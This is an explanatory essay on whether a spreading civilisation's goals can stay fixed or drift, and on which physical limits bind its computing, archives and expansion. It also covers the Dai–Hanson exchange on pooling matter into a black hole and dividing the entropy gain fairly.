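*The current era is the only chance of setting up game rules*, a LessWrong post relaying points from Sandberg's blog in 2010, concludes that a civilisation must settle its rules before it disperses. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions coordinated before launch could last after colonies lose contact, especially if they partly enforce themselves. For example, a civilisation that wants to save its matter could leave machines in each region to stop anyone from using it early.

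*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), as summarised on the EA Forum, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of values without losing any information. With enough investment, people could also build institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something external stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. These are mostly claims about what is feasible, and the paper discusses only briefly how likely it is.

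*What is lock-in* gives Riedel's definition, that values are locked in when an AGI singleton has them and they do not change over time. It also quotes a broader definition, that any feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. By this definition, a civilisation could also lock in its own division, for example through a permanent treaty that gives each faction its own galaxies and no say over anyone else's.

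A written goal is fairly easy to copy accurately. Suppose it takes a billion bits to describe, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors per check. With three copies that correct each other by majority vote, a bit goes wrong only if it flips in at least two of them, so the colony can expect one error in about 330 checks. With five copies, it can expect one in about 100 million checks. Sandberg and colleagues report that a system that keeps adding backups, even very slowly, has some chance of surviving forever. These calculations assume that errors in different copies are independent, which isn't true if somebody edits them all.

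Finnveden and colleagues also list reasons why institutions lost their values in the past, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. A civilisation that had no neighbours and consisted of machines that didn't age would avoid the first two. Technological and social changes could still affect it, because its colonies would develop different technologies and ways of life.

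Locking in a goal early could also preserve a mistake. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that can't renegotiate its plans after launch may be wise to leave room for several theories of what is valuable. Each colony would then have some freedom to choose between them, which would make distant colonies more likely to reach different conclusions.

### How a goal could drift

A colony can keep a perfect copy of its instructions and still change what it does. Suppose the founders order every colony to preserve the memories of all persons. Centuries later, the colonies start making simple simulated minds that the founders never imagined, and they disagree about whether these minds are persons. Comparing their copies of the order won't reveal a mistake, because the copies are identical. The founders could also send each colony a copy of a trusted judge, which the colony could restart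 from its original state for every new question. But colonies that described the question differently might still get different answers.

Human history gives some reason to expect drift. Robin Hanson, interviewed about his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, says that people who reach old age find that their culture has changed, apparently including its deepest values. This happened among people who could easily talk to each other, so contact alone doesn't keep values fixed. But humans have to teach their values to each new generation, while machines could copy theirs directly. Hanson's observation therefore applies better to colonies whose members learn their values from experience, as humans do, than to machines that store a goal separately from everything else they learn.

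A colony's values can also change because some groups grow faster than others, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one member in a million has a slightly different goal, and the number of members with this goal grows 2% more per generation than the rest of the colony. After about 700 generations, they make up half the colony. The founders could prevent this by controlling who may reproduce, but those controls would have to work in every colony.

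*On Expansion into the Galaxy* (Gilster, 2005) describes a model by Claudius Gros that doesn't assume that colonies automatically inherit all the characteristics of their parent civilisation. This let Gros drop another common assumption, that every expanding civilisation stops after a certain time. The model shows how much can depend on inheritance, but it isn't evidence that colonies would change.

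The more colonies a civilisation has, the harder it is to keep them all committed to the same goal. If it founds a million colonies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the shared goal, the chance that they all keep it is only about 37%. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar point about why we see no aliens. An explanation that requires every civilisation to behave the same way fails if one civilisation, or even one group within a civilisation, behaves differently. A colony with a new goal may not matter much if it stays where it is, but it could matter a great deal if it spreads faster than the others.

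### What lasting unity and drift predict

Two colonies that have observed the same things should make the same choices if their goals last, however far apart they are and however long ago they separated. If goals drift, their choices should sometimes differ, and the differences should tend to grow with time since their last common ancestor, as they do between languages. Habits that help a group grow should also become more common over time, whether or not the founders wanted them to.

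These predictions would be difficult to test by watching how colonies behave, because a team's members also act differently when they have different information. Critch's rule for founders with different beliefs complicates the test further, because it gives more weight to founders whose predictions come true. Two colonies that observe different things could therefore favour different founders and pursue noticeably different goals while both follow the original agreement exactly.

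The two views also lead to different conclusions about saving. If goals last, a colony can leave its stock unguarded near others that share its goal, even if it hasn't heard from them for a million years. If goals drift, this becomes riskier over time. Suppose a neighbouring colony has a 0.1% chance in each generation of abandoning the shared goal and seizing the stock. After about 1,390 generations, the chance that it has done so exceeds 75%, so waiting that long isn't worthwhile even if it would quadruple what the stock can compute.

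This risk ends once the expansion of the universe carries the neighbour out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues point out that civilisations worried about invasion would welcome the growing distances. Two clusters with opposite goals could then each save their matter and guard it only against their own members.

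## The physical limits and how a goal decides which one binds

A civilisation that acts as one agent faces the same physical limits whatever it wants, but its goal determines which one holds it back. The table below lists the main limits. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how much one kilogram of matter could compute. The memory formula comes from Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), and the values for signal delay, reachable mass and decay come from Sandberg and colleagues. In the formulas, k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

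| Limit | Formula | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-energy | mc² | The most energy a mass m can release | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules for one kilogram |
| Erasure (Landauer) | kT ln 2 | The least energy that turns into heat when a computer erases one bit into surroundings at temperature T | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin |
| Speed (Margolus–Levitin) | 2E/πħ | The most operations per second with energy E | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second for one kilogram |
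| Memory (Bekenstein) | 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | The most bits in a sphere of radius R with energy E | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere |
| Signal delay | 2R/c | The time light takes to cross a sphere of radius R | 326 million years for 50 megaparsecs |
| Reachable mass | (4π/3)D³ρ | The mass within the greatest distance D that probes can reach, at average density ρ | 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms for probes at 99% of the speed of light |
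| Decay of matter | e^(−t/τ) | The share of protons left after time t, if they last τ on average | τ of at least 10³⁴ years |

### Ceilings and what matter allows

A computer takes a step when it changes to a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the previous one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that such a change takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

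Their proof treats a state as a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state t seconds later is a complex number, which is zero when the two are fully distinguishable. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to every level shows that the real part of the overlap is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so t must be at least h/(4E).

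With a joule of energy, a machine can flip back and forth between two states at most about 6 × 10³³ times per second. Each step in a long sequence of different states takes twice as long, so the limit there is about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because a thousand processors with a thousandth of the energy each run a thousandth as fast. Few systems can reach the limit exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some chance of being in each of its possible states never reaches it.

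The memory limit is even further from anything a civilisation could build. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a litre could hold about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, but only if the matter became radiation at about 590 million kelvin. The Bekenstein limit is 75 billion times higher. If ordinary matter stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, a kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same kind of limits to the whole universe. Sandberg and Manheim's *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) quotes his estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits so far.

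The amount of mass a civilisation can use depends on how fast its probes travel and what it needs the mass for. Probes at half the speed of light can reach only about a thirty-sixth as much mass as probes at 99%. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the mass within reach of the faster probes is dark matter, less than 1% is in stars, and about one part in 85,000 is in planets and other condensed matter. A civilisation might be able to use dark matter as fuel, but it probably couldn't build computers out of it. It could therefore run out of building material long before it ran out of energy.

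### Reversible computing and the cost of errors

An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. The basic laws of physics never merge different states in this way, so the missing information must go somewhere. The computer can keep it by moving it to another bit of memory. But if the information goes into the random motion of molecules, entropy rises, and Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy this takes.

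A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two alone and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three. A computer can carry out any calculation with gates of this kind.

These gates leave a lot of intermediate results in memory. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the calculation and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards until everything except the copy has returned to its original state. If a calculation produces a million intermediate bits and a 100-bit answer, erasing the intermediate bits would use up a million bits of negentropy. Bennett's method uses up only the 100 blank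 bits that hold the answer, but it needs room for a million more while it runs and takes about twice as long. Reversible computing can therefore make memory or time the binding limit instead of negentropy.

Errors limit this saving. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a bit and corrects them by majority vote. It changes 001, 010 or 100 to 000, which merges several states into one, as the AND gate does. The computer can't undo the error by running backwards, because the disturbance came from outside the calculation. It can instead record which copy was wrong, but these records eventually fill the memory, and clearing them uses one bit of negentropy for each bit erased.

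Lloyd calculates that his one-kilogram computer, running at full speed, would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of its errors, slightly more than the Sun's output. He concludes that such a computer should run more slowly than the laws of physics allow.

### As much computation as possible

If a unified civilisation wants to perform as many operations as it can and doesn't care when, its best speed balances friction against errors, as Bennett and colleagues describe. If an operation that lasts t seconds loses a/t bits to friction and bt bits to errors, the total loss is smallest when t = √(a/b).

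For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.01, an operation uses the least negentropy when it takes 10 seconds. It then uses 0.2 bits, half because of friction and half because of errors. An operation that takes 1 second or 100 seconds uses 1.01 bits. With 100 processors and a million bits of negentropy, the civilisation can perform five million operations in just under six days. Negentropy is the binding limit, because another bit would allow five more operations, while another processor would only let the civilisation finish earlier.

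With a one-day deadline, the processors complete the most operations, about 2.8 million, by spending about 3.1 seconds on each, which uses up all the negentropy. Another processor or more time would let them run a little more slowly and waste less on friction, so processors and time are now scarce too. A deadline, such as the decay of its matter, therefore gives the civilisation more than one binding limit, even though its goal is still total computation.

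A civilisation that hasn't yet claimed all the matter it can reach may be able to get more negentropy by expanding. In that case, its shortage of negentropy is due to the limit on how far its probes can travel.

### The soonest answer to a serial problem

In a serial problem, each step needs the result of the previous one. In the extreme case, every part of the computer must receive that result before any part can continue. A supercluster-sized computer 100 megaparsecs across has a signal delay of 326 million years, so it can complete only about 3 × 10²⁵ such steps in 10³⁴ years. A computer one metre wide has a delay of 3.3 nanoseconds, so it can complete about 10⁵⁰ steps in the same time and match the larger one's total in only 3.2 billion years.

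The binding limit here is signal delay, and therefore size, so a smaller computer would reach the answer sooner but more fuel wouldn't help. Negentropy hardly matters. A metre-wide sphere at 300 kelvin radiates about 1,400 watts, enough to erase 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bits between one step and the next. Running it for all 10³⁴ years would use the mass-energy of fewer than three Jupiters, and the planets and other condensed matter in a supercluster have hundreds of trillions of times as much.

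The civilisation can shrink its computer only until the material has just enough room for the memory the problem needs, at which point memory density is the binding limit. Suppose the problem needs 10²⁷ bits. Sandberg reports an estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre for molecular memory, which would make the computer about 73 centimetres across. He also considers white dwarf matter, which might store 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre. The computer would then be less than 3 millimetres across and could take a step about 270 times as often, though Sandberg thinks it is less clear that such matter could process information.

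Heat can prevent further shrinking even earlier, because a smaller computer has less surface to lose heat through. Lloyd finds that only a black hole would be compact enough for a signal to cross it in about the time it takes to flip a bit. His one-litre computer could flip each bit about ten billion times while a signal crossed it, so even a machine that size works mostly in parallel.

Parallel problems, such as running as many separate happy minds as possible, don't have this difficulty. Lloyd recommends spreading energy evenly through a large volume for such problems and concentrating it for serial ones.

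Many problems combine serial work with work that can run in parallel. Suppose a project for the supercluster-sized computer has a million steps, and 1% of them require the whole machine to update. Those 10,000 updates would take about 3.3 trillion years, however fast the other steps are. The civilisation would do better to move the serial part into a small computer and use the rest of its matter for the parallel part.

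### A lasting archive

An archive has to keep its contents unchanged, so it is idle most of the time. Heat can flip a stored bit by pushing it over the energy barrier between 0 and 1. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of roughly e^(−B/kT), where B is the height of the barrier. A barrier of 50kT gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and doubling the barrier reduces it to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A bit can also cross the barrier by quantum tunnelling, but this becomes less likely as the part that stores it gets heavier and larger.

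An archive can therefore save negentropy by using more matter for each bit. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster with 10⁴³ kilograms of usable matter could hold at most about 10⁶⁹ bits, because matter comes in atoms. At that size, the barriers would still be some 15 orders of magnitude higher than necessary, and repairs would be very rare. A civilisation that wants the largest archive will therefore run out of matter first, while one that wants a fixed set of records to last as long as possible is limited by the decay of matter. Even if protons never decay, solids flow like liquids over about 10⁶⁵ years, so the archive would still need some repairs and eventually use up its negentropy.

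How much information a civilisation could store depends heavily on the form of storage. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the ordinary matter in the Milky Way could store about 9 × 10⁶⁶ bits as a pattern of two kinds of carbon atom. If the civilisation converted the galaxy's entire mass, including its dark matter, into light and kept it circulating over long distances, the light could hold about 10¹⁰⁵ bits.

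An archive that people want to consult is also limited by how fast it can be read. Reading 10²³ bits through a single channel that carries a trillion bits per second takes over 3,000 years. A civilisation that wants quick answers from its archive may therefore need more channels before it needs more storage.

### Value that needs contact

A goal that depends on contact between distant parts can still favour a large civilisation. Suppose every star in a region takes part in a conversation. Each round takes as long as a signal needs to cross the region, and its value equals the number of stars taking part. Doubling the region's radius brings in eight times as many stars but allows only half as many rounds in the same time, so the conversation's total value is four times as great. If the civilisation cared only about the number of rounds, it would make the region as small as possible.

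The expansion of the universe limits this growth to regions that gravity holds together. Sandberg and colleagues cite a rule that, to stay together, a structure must have a mass, in trillions of solar masses, of more than about three times the cube of its radius in megaparsecs. A region with a radius of 2 megaparsecs would therefore need more than about 24 trillion solar masses. The binding limit is the mass that gravity will hold in one place, even though the civilisation's probes could reach much more.

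It might relax this limit by bringing matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if colonists travelled out at the speed of light and used some of the matter they found to send the rest back, about 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive. That is about 2,700 times the mass of the original supercluster, but the yield would fall about a hundredfold if the colonists couldn't use gas and dark matter to power the move. A civilisation that valued happiness wherever it occurred could use the matter where it was, so it would have no reason to accept this loss.

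### Value that levels off

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how the value of a future depends on the resources people use to create it. If value is linear in resources, twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that aims to maximise linear value will therefore want to claim almost all the resources it can.

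A civilisation will also want to know the best use for the resources it claims. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a few uses are probably far better than almost all the others. If a civilisation could double the value of each galaxy by spending 1% of its resources on research, that research would be worth almost as much as a second set of galaxies. A lack of knowledge may then limit the civilisation as much as a lack of territory does.

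Bounded value can never exceed some maximum. Suppose a civilisation values x galaxies at 1 − e^(−x). It has 10 galaxies, which bring it within 0.005% of the maximum, and a 90% chance of surviving and keeping them. Another 10 galaxies would raise its expected value by only 0.00004, while raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.01. The civilisation would give up as many as 5.5 of its 10 galaxies for that extra percentage point, whereas one with linear value would give up only about a ninth of one galaxy.

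The bounded civilisation lacks security, so it will spend its spare matter on guards, backup copies and repairs. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations with bounded goals might be content to stay at home, but warn that this would be risky if others were expanding. Such a civilisation might claim nearby galaxies just to keep rivals out.

A bound doesn't always have this effect. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish a limit on the value of the whole universe from a limit on the difference one civilisation can make. Suppose others have already created a trillion galaxies' worth of value, and the universe's total value follows the curve 1 − e^(−x/10¹²). Our 20 billion galaxies would cover such a small part of this curve that it would be almost straight, and the second 10 billion would be worth 99% as much as the first. This civilisation would expand just as one with linear value would.

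Even when the bound applies to the civilisation's own contribution, bad outcomes can dominate its choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that add up good and bad things separately and apply a bound to each total. Suppose the good in one star system brings a civilisation halfway to the maximum, each further system halves the remaining gap, and the bad total grows by the same rule. If a thousandth of everything the civilisation builds goes wrong, 10 star systems are worth about 0.99 of the maximum, but 1,000 are worth only 0.5, because further growth adds almost nothing to the good total and keeps adding to the bad one. The civilisation should stop expanding until it can reduce its rate of mistakes, so its binding limit is how reliably it can control what it builds.

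Moorhouse and MacAskill find most bounded views either implausible or about as hard to satisfy as linear ones. They object, among other things, to counting only the difference one civilisation makes. But they are asking which moral views we should accept. A civilisation could have a bounded goal even if it would be wrong to have one, and that goal would still determine what it was short of.

### Value that is discounted

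A civilisation that discounts the future will care most about matter it can use soon. Sandberg and Manheim point out that expansion at the speed of light can increase its stock no faster than the cube of time, while discounting reduces the value of later benefits exponentially. If matter is evenly spread and the discount rate is r, the discounted value of using the stock in a given year peaks in year 3/r. At 1% a year, the peak comes after about 300 years, and about 99% of the value the civilisation can ever create comes in the first 1,000 years. Matter more than 1,000 light years away is worth almost nothing to it. Its binding limits are the amount of matter nearby and how fast it can use that matter.

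At a discount rate of one part in ten billion a year, the peak would come after 30 billion years, and distant galaxies would be worth claiming. The expansion of the universe would then limit the civilisation before discounting did.

Some reasons for discounting don't apply over such long periods. People often discount future benefits because they could invest today and have more later. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that 2% annual growth would multiply the world's output by about 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years. The matter within reach can't support that, so long-term returns must fall and this reason weakens. A civilisation that discounts the future because it might not survive still has reason to do so, and it would benefit from more security as well as more speed.

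If a civilisation discounts by the time it experiences rather than the time that passes, it can switch itself off while its probes travel and lose nothing by the delay. Territory, negentropy or security may then be the binding limit, as for a patient civilisation.

### Whether nearly every goal calls for more computation

Sandberg and colleagues give two reasons for their assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. If value lies in states of the world, such as happy minds or knowledge, making more of them takes more resources. If value lies in actions, any action with a noticeable effect must change the state of the world, which is a change of information. They claim only that computation would be useful for almost any goal, not that every civilisation wants it for its own sake.

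The argument about actions shows that computation and action are subject to some of the same physical limits, but not that more computation always brings more value. Every action may change some information, but the value of the action need not depend on how much it changes. A civilisation might value one sculpture and not another, even if making each required equally many changes to its atoms.

A civilisation might want some computation, but not as much as possible. One that wanted to leave most galaxies untouched would need computers to watch for intruders and plan its defence, but after a certain point each new computer would use up some of the wilderness the civilisation was trying to protect. One that wanted only to prevent suffering would have reason to control a lot of territory, but might prefer to leave it empty.

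Even a goal that calls for more information technology may have little use for processing. Sandberg and Manheim mention an AI that cares only about the size of the number in one of its memory registers. It can fill the register with ones and stop computing, so memory is its only limit apart from keeping the register safe. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the AI would risk its entire memory for a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining ten more bits.

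Economists often assume that people always want more of something. Sandberg and Manheim accept this as a description of ordinary choices but point out that the assumption must eventually fail, since a large enough quantity of blueberries would be a disaster. A civilisation could keep finding new things to want, but nothing in physics guarantees that it will.

Some goals need physical resources but not computation. The galactic art projects that Bennett and colleagues describe use up negentropy through friction, so a civilisation devoted to them could face the same binding limit as one devoted to computation. But Sandberg and colleagues consider that some process might turn energy into value without computing. The value produced per joule would then not depend on temperature, and their case for waiting until the universe is colder would not apply.

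## Whether to pool matter in one black hole

Twice as much ordinary matter usually yields twice as much negentropy, so two owners gain none by combining their matter. Black holes are an exception, because their entropy grows with the square of their mass. If a civilisation could use that entropy, its members would have a reason to pool their matter even if they wanted it for different purposes.

The idea goes back to a mailing-list exchange in December 1997. *The ultimate refrigerator* (Dai, 1997) proposed that advanced civilisations could use black holes to get rid of waste heat. A civilisation can easily cool its computers to about 3 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe. Dai put the temperature of a black hole with the Sun's mass at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, at which erasing a bit would take about 300 million times less energy than at 3 kelvin. The civilisation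 could build an insulating shell around the hole, or orbit it with radiators facing inwards. Dai expected advanced civilisations to live near black holes, where they would be hard to detect because they would give off almost no radiation.

Sandberg replied to Dai that he liked the idea. He warned that specks of dust falling into the hole would release bursts of radiation. He also said the hole's surface area would limit how much entropy it could absorb each second, though he thought this limit was probably very high.

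Hanson objected in his reply to Dai that negentropy is the real resource, and that a colder computer needs just as much of it to erase a bit. He agreed that advanced civilisations would want black holes, but his reason was that they are by far the largest source of negentropy. In a later message, Hanson (1997) argued that if cold erasure had a real advantage, someone could build a perpetual motion machine by erasing bits at a low temperature and randomising them again at a high one.

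Dai replied that a heat engine does this. It isn't a perpetual motion machine, because its hot side cools and its cold side warms until it stops. A black hole is an unusual cold side, since it gets colder as it absorbs energy. Hanson then pointed out that a civilisation could erase its bits at a high temperature and use a heat engine to move free energy from the cold source to the hot one. Dai accepted that this would have the same effect. They also agreed that cooling a computer below the temperature of the best available heat sink gains nothing. Bennett and colleagues later added that cooling needs negentropy but doesn't have to use it up, because the civilisation can recover it when the computer warms again.

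### Why the entropy grows with the square of the mass

The table gives the standard formulas for a non-rotating black hole of mass M, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 converts it into bits. A trillion solar masses is roughly the mass of the Milky Way.

| Property | Formula | One solar mass | A trillion solar masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2GM/c² | 3 kilometres | 0.3 light years |
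| Entropy | 4πkGM²/(ħc) | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits | 1.5 × 10¹⁰¹ bits |
| Temperature | ħc³/(8πGMk) | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin | 6.2 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin |

*Hawking for everyone* (2024) explains that a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface beyond which nothing can return. The horizon's radius is proportional to the hole's mass, and its area is proportional to the square of the radius, so doubling the mass quadruples the entropy.

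The temperature gives the same result. *Black holes and bits* (2026) relates temperature to entropy through the first law of thermodynamics, by which adding a little energy to a hole raises its entropy by that energy divided by its temperature. Every kilogram brings the same energy, c² joules, but a heavier hole is colder, so a kilogram adds more entropy to it. A kilogram dropped into a hole of mass M adds 8πkGM/(ħc), and summing these contributions from zero mass up to M gives a total entropy of 4πkGM²/(ħc).

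According to *Remarks on black hole entropy* (2018), one kilogram falling into a black hole of ten billion solar masses adds about as much entropy as a star has. *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014) estimates that a black hole of a million solar masses has more entropy than everything in the observable universe other than black holes.

Dai ended the exchange by asking whether matter could have entropy that grew with the square of its mass without forming a black hole. A civilisation could use such matter as memory and never have to erase anything. The circulating light that Sandberg and Manheim consider could hold more information than a black hole of the same mass, but for a galaxy's mass the light would have to travel much further than the hole's diameter of 0.6 light years.

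### Dividing the gain

In 2009 Dai turned the idea into a game about fair division. Suppose we measure entropy so that a black hole of mass 1 has an entropy of 1. A owns 3 units of matter and B owns 2. Every useful activity produces entropy, so the most entropy they can produce limits what they can do. Separately, A can produce 9 units of entropy and B can produce 4, for a total of 13, but together they can produce 25.

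Dai used the Shapley value to split the 25. It gives each owner the average of what they add across every order in which the owners could join the group. If A joins first, A adds 9 and B adds the remaining 16. If B joins first, B adds 4 and A adds 21. A's average is 15 and B's is 10. Each gets 6 more than they would alone, which is half the gain of 12.

The same method works for any number of owners. An owner with mass m who joins a group with mass G raises the total from G² to (G + m)², adding m² + 2mG. Every other owner comes earlier in half of the possible orders, so if the total mass is M, the group the newcomer joins has an average mass of (M − m)/2. Substituting this for G gives the owner's share as m² + m(M − m) = mM, which is their own mass multiplied by everyone's total mass.

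The formula m² + 2mG also shows that an owner adds more to a larger group. Someone with 1 unit of matter produces 1 unit of entropy alone, but adds 11 to a group of mass 5 and 21 to a group of mass 10. Existing members also gain. If this newcomer joins A and B, the total rises from 25 to 36, and A gets 18 instead of 15. No subgroup can do better by leaving, because a subgroup of mass G receives G × M if it stays but produces only G² alone, and the whole group's mass M is larger than G.

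Many other divisions are stable. A and B both gain from any agreement that gives A more than 9 and B more than 4, so a tough bargainer could push the other owner's share close to its minimum. These minimums assume that an owner who stays out can keep their matter. If the larger group could seize B's 2 units, B might have to accept less than 4.

The simple formula also depends on the value of a group's matter growing with the square of its mass. If it grew with the cube, an owner with 2 units and another with 1 could together create a value of 27, and the Shapley value would give them 17 and 10. But if the first owner gave 1 unit to a friend, all three would own 1 unit and get 9 each, so the owner and the friend would have 18 between them. Dai worried about this kind of manipulation. Dividing the total in proportion to mass prevents it, and when value grows with the square, this gives the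 same answer as the Shapley value.

### What the owners have to agree on

A might want music and B might want proofs. A can make more music with 15 units than with 9, and B can write more proofs with 10 than with 4. They only need to agree on how to divide the units. Owners with different utility functions therefore have a reason to pool their matter, as long as their agreement is enforceable. Negentropy can be the binding limit for a civilisation of such owners, just as it can for one with a single goal.

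Enforcement matters because nobody can take their matter back out of the hole. Suppose A would get nothing if B seized control of the hole. A should then join only if the chance that B keeps the agreement is more than 60%, since 60% of 15 is the 9 that A could have alone. B has less to lose, so it needs only a 40% chance that A keeps the agreement.

In his follow-up post, *the popularization bias*, Dai concluded from the game that value probably grows more than proportionally with matter, and that huge gains from cooperation follow from the laws of physics. He suggested that this makes the far future less likely to be a free-for-all. But the square law concerns entropy, and Dai acknowledged that value might not be proportional to entropy. For an owner with a bounded goal, it isn't.

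### Whether one hole would lead to one ruler

Pooling could also make a civilisation more unified. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a civilisation that gathers its mass is much easier to control centrally than one that spreads out. Any of many different values could then come to dominate, depending on which arose first. If so, the physical limit a civilisation faces and how unified it is each help to determine the other.

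Shorter signal delays support part of this argument. The Milky Way's stars are spread over roughly 100,000 light years, but people living just outside a black hole with the galaxy's mass could send a message to the far side in about a year. They could make decisions together and quickly notice if someone broke the rules. Guards at the hole could also cut off anyone's access to it, which would be much harder with a resource spread over billions of stars.

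But people who are close together can still have different goals. Another commenter suggested treating the hole like a public company whose owners hold shares in proportion to the matter they put in. Such a company could have millions of owners with different aims, and a council that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Concentrating the matter makes a single ruler more feasible and gives people more reason to fight for control of the hole. Owners who fear a takeover may therefore prefer several smaller holes, even though these produce less entropy in total.

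### Getting the matter to the hole

Moving matter uses up some of it. Suppose A's 3 units of matter stay in place and B's 2 units have to travel. If a fraction f of B's matter arrives, the hole's entropy is (3 + 2f)². This is more than the 13 they could produce separately only if f is greater than about 0.3, so they should stay apart if B would lose more than about 70% of its matter on the way.

With many owners, pooling can be worthwhile despite much larger losses. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that about 35% of the mass within reach could be brought back to one supercluster if the machinery to move it were already in place. If colonists have to travel out first, the figure falls to 7.7%, or about 2,700 supercluster masses out of about 35,000. Let a hole of one supercluster mass have an entropy of 1. Turning all the mass within reach into 35,000 such holes would give a total entropy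 of 35,000, while a single hole of 2,700 supercluster masses would have an entropy of about 7.3 million, about 200 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the losses. Without gas and dark matter to power the move, the single hole would have a mass of only about 27 and an entropy of about 730, so 35,000 separate holes would be much better. The civilisation would do better still by collecting only nearby matter, because less of it is lost. The expansion of the universe also sets a deadline for starting to move the matter. Before that deadline, speed and territory may limit a civilisation more than negentropy does, even if its only aim is to build the largest possible hole.

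### Using the entropy

The 25 units in Dai's game are an upper limit, and most ways of building the hole would waste them. If A and B first made separate holes with masses of 3 and 2 and then let them collide, the collision could raise the total entropy from 13 to nearly 25 without erasing any bits. It would also release some energy as gravitational waves. If the waves carried off 5% of the mass, the new hole would have a mass of 4.75 and an entropy of about 22.6.

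Opatrný and Richterek's *Black hole heat engine* describes a better way to combine two holes, which keeps the total entropy the same and turns the lost mass into useful work. In the example, the combined hole would keep an entropy of 13, so its mass would be the square root of 13, or about 3.6. A and B would get the remaining 1.4 units of mass as work. They could use this energy to erase bits and put the waste heat into the hole. With perfect efficiency, the hole would end up with a mass of 5 and an entropy of 25, and all 12 extra units of entropy would come from erasing bits.

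Perfect efficiency would take an extremely long time. Dai calculated that a shell at 1 kelvin around a hole of one solar mass would send 6.2 watts into it and get rid of 6.5 × 10²³ bits per second. But that heat would raise the hole's entropy by 16 million times as much as it lowered the shell's, wasting nearly all of the hole's capacity. A shell only twice as hot as the hole would use half of the capacity, but by Dai's formula it would get rid of only about 1,100 bits per second.

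At that efficiency, feeding one more solar mass of energy into the hole would take about 10⁶⁷ years, and ordinary matter may decay long before then. If the shell is always twice as hot as the hole, doubling the hole's mass quadruples its entropy but halves the number of bits it can absorb per second, so using its full capacity takes eight times as long. Hanson warned in 1997 that the process would be very slow, and years later suggested in *for the fermi paradox fans* that the time needed to build huge black holes and then "to milk" them sets the strongest limit on when a civilisation spends its negentropy.

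The owners may therefore disagree about how to use the hole even after they agree on their shares. An impatient owner will want a hotter shell than a patient one, because a hotter shell absorbs more bits now, though it wastes more. In Dai's game the players divide a fixed total, but in practice the total depends on how quickly the owners use the hole.

A civilisation that wants quick access to information may not want a large black hole. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, expect advanced civilisations to make many microscopic black holes instead of a few large ones, because larger holes need less energy to store each bit but take longer to read. In their theory, the reading time grows with the cube of the mass. One hole of mass 10 could hold ten times as much information as ten holes of mass 1, but would take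 a thousand times as long to read. This depends on a speculative account of how black holes store information and how someone could retrieve it.

The sky may also become a better heat sink than the hole. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in about 520 billion years, the background radiation will be colder than a hole of a billion solar masses. The background will eventually settle near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, far colder than even a galaxy-sized hole. If the civilisation could then release all its heat into the background, each kilogram would allow the same number of erasures wherever it was, and A and B would gain nothing by pooling. Whether it makes sense to wait for a colder universe is disputed. Dai already recognised the problem in 1997, when he wrote that in a universe that kept cooling, patient civilisations should hoard their energy instead of turning it into black holes.

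### Who owns the matter

The game assumes that A owns 3 units of matter and B owns 2. Dai himself questioned this assumption, and said that our views about fair shares would change drastically if individuals didn't own matter. Neither A nor B made the matter, and A may own more only because A's probes arrived first.

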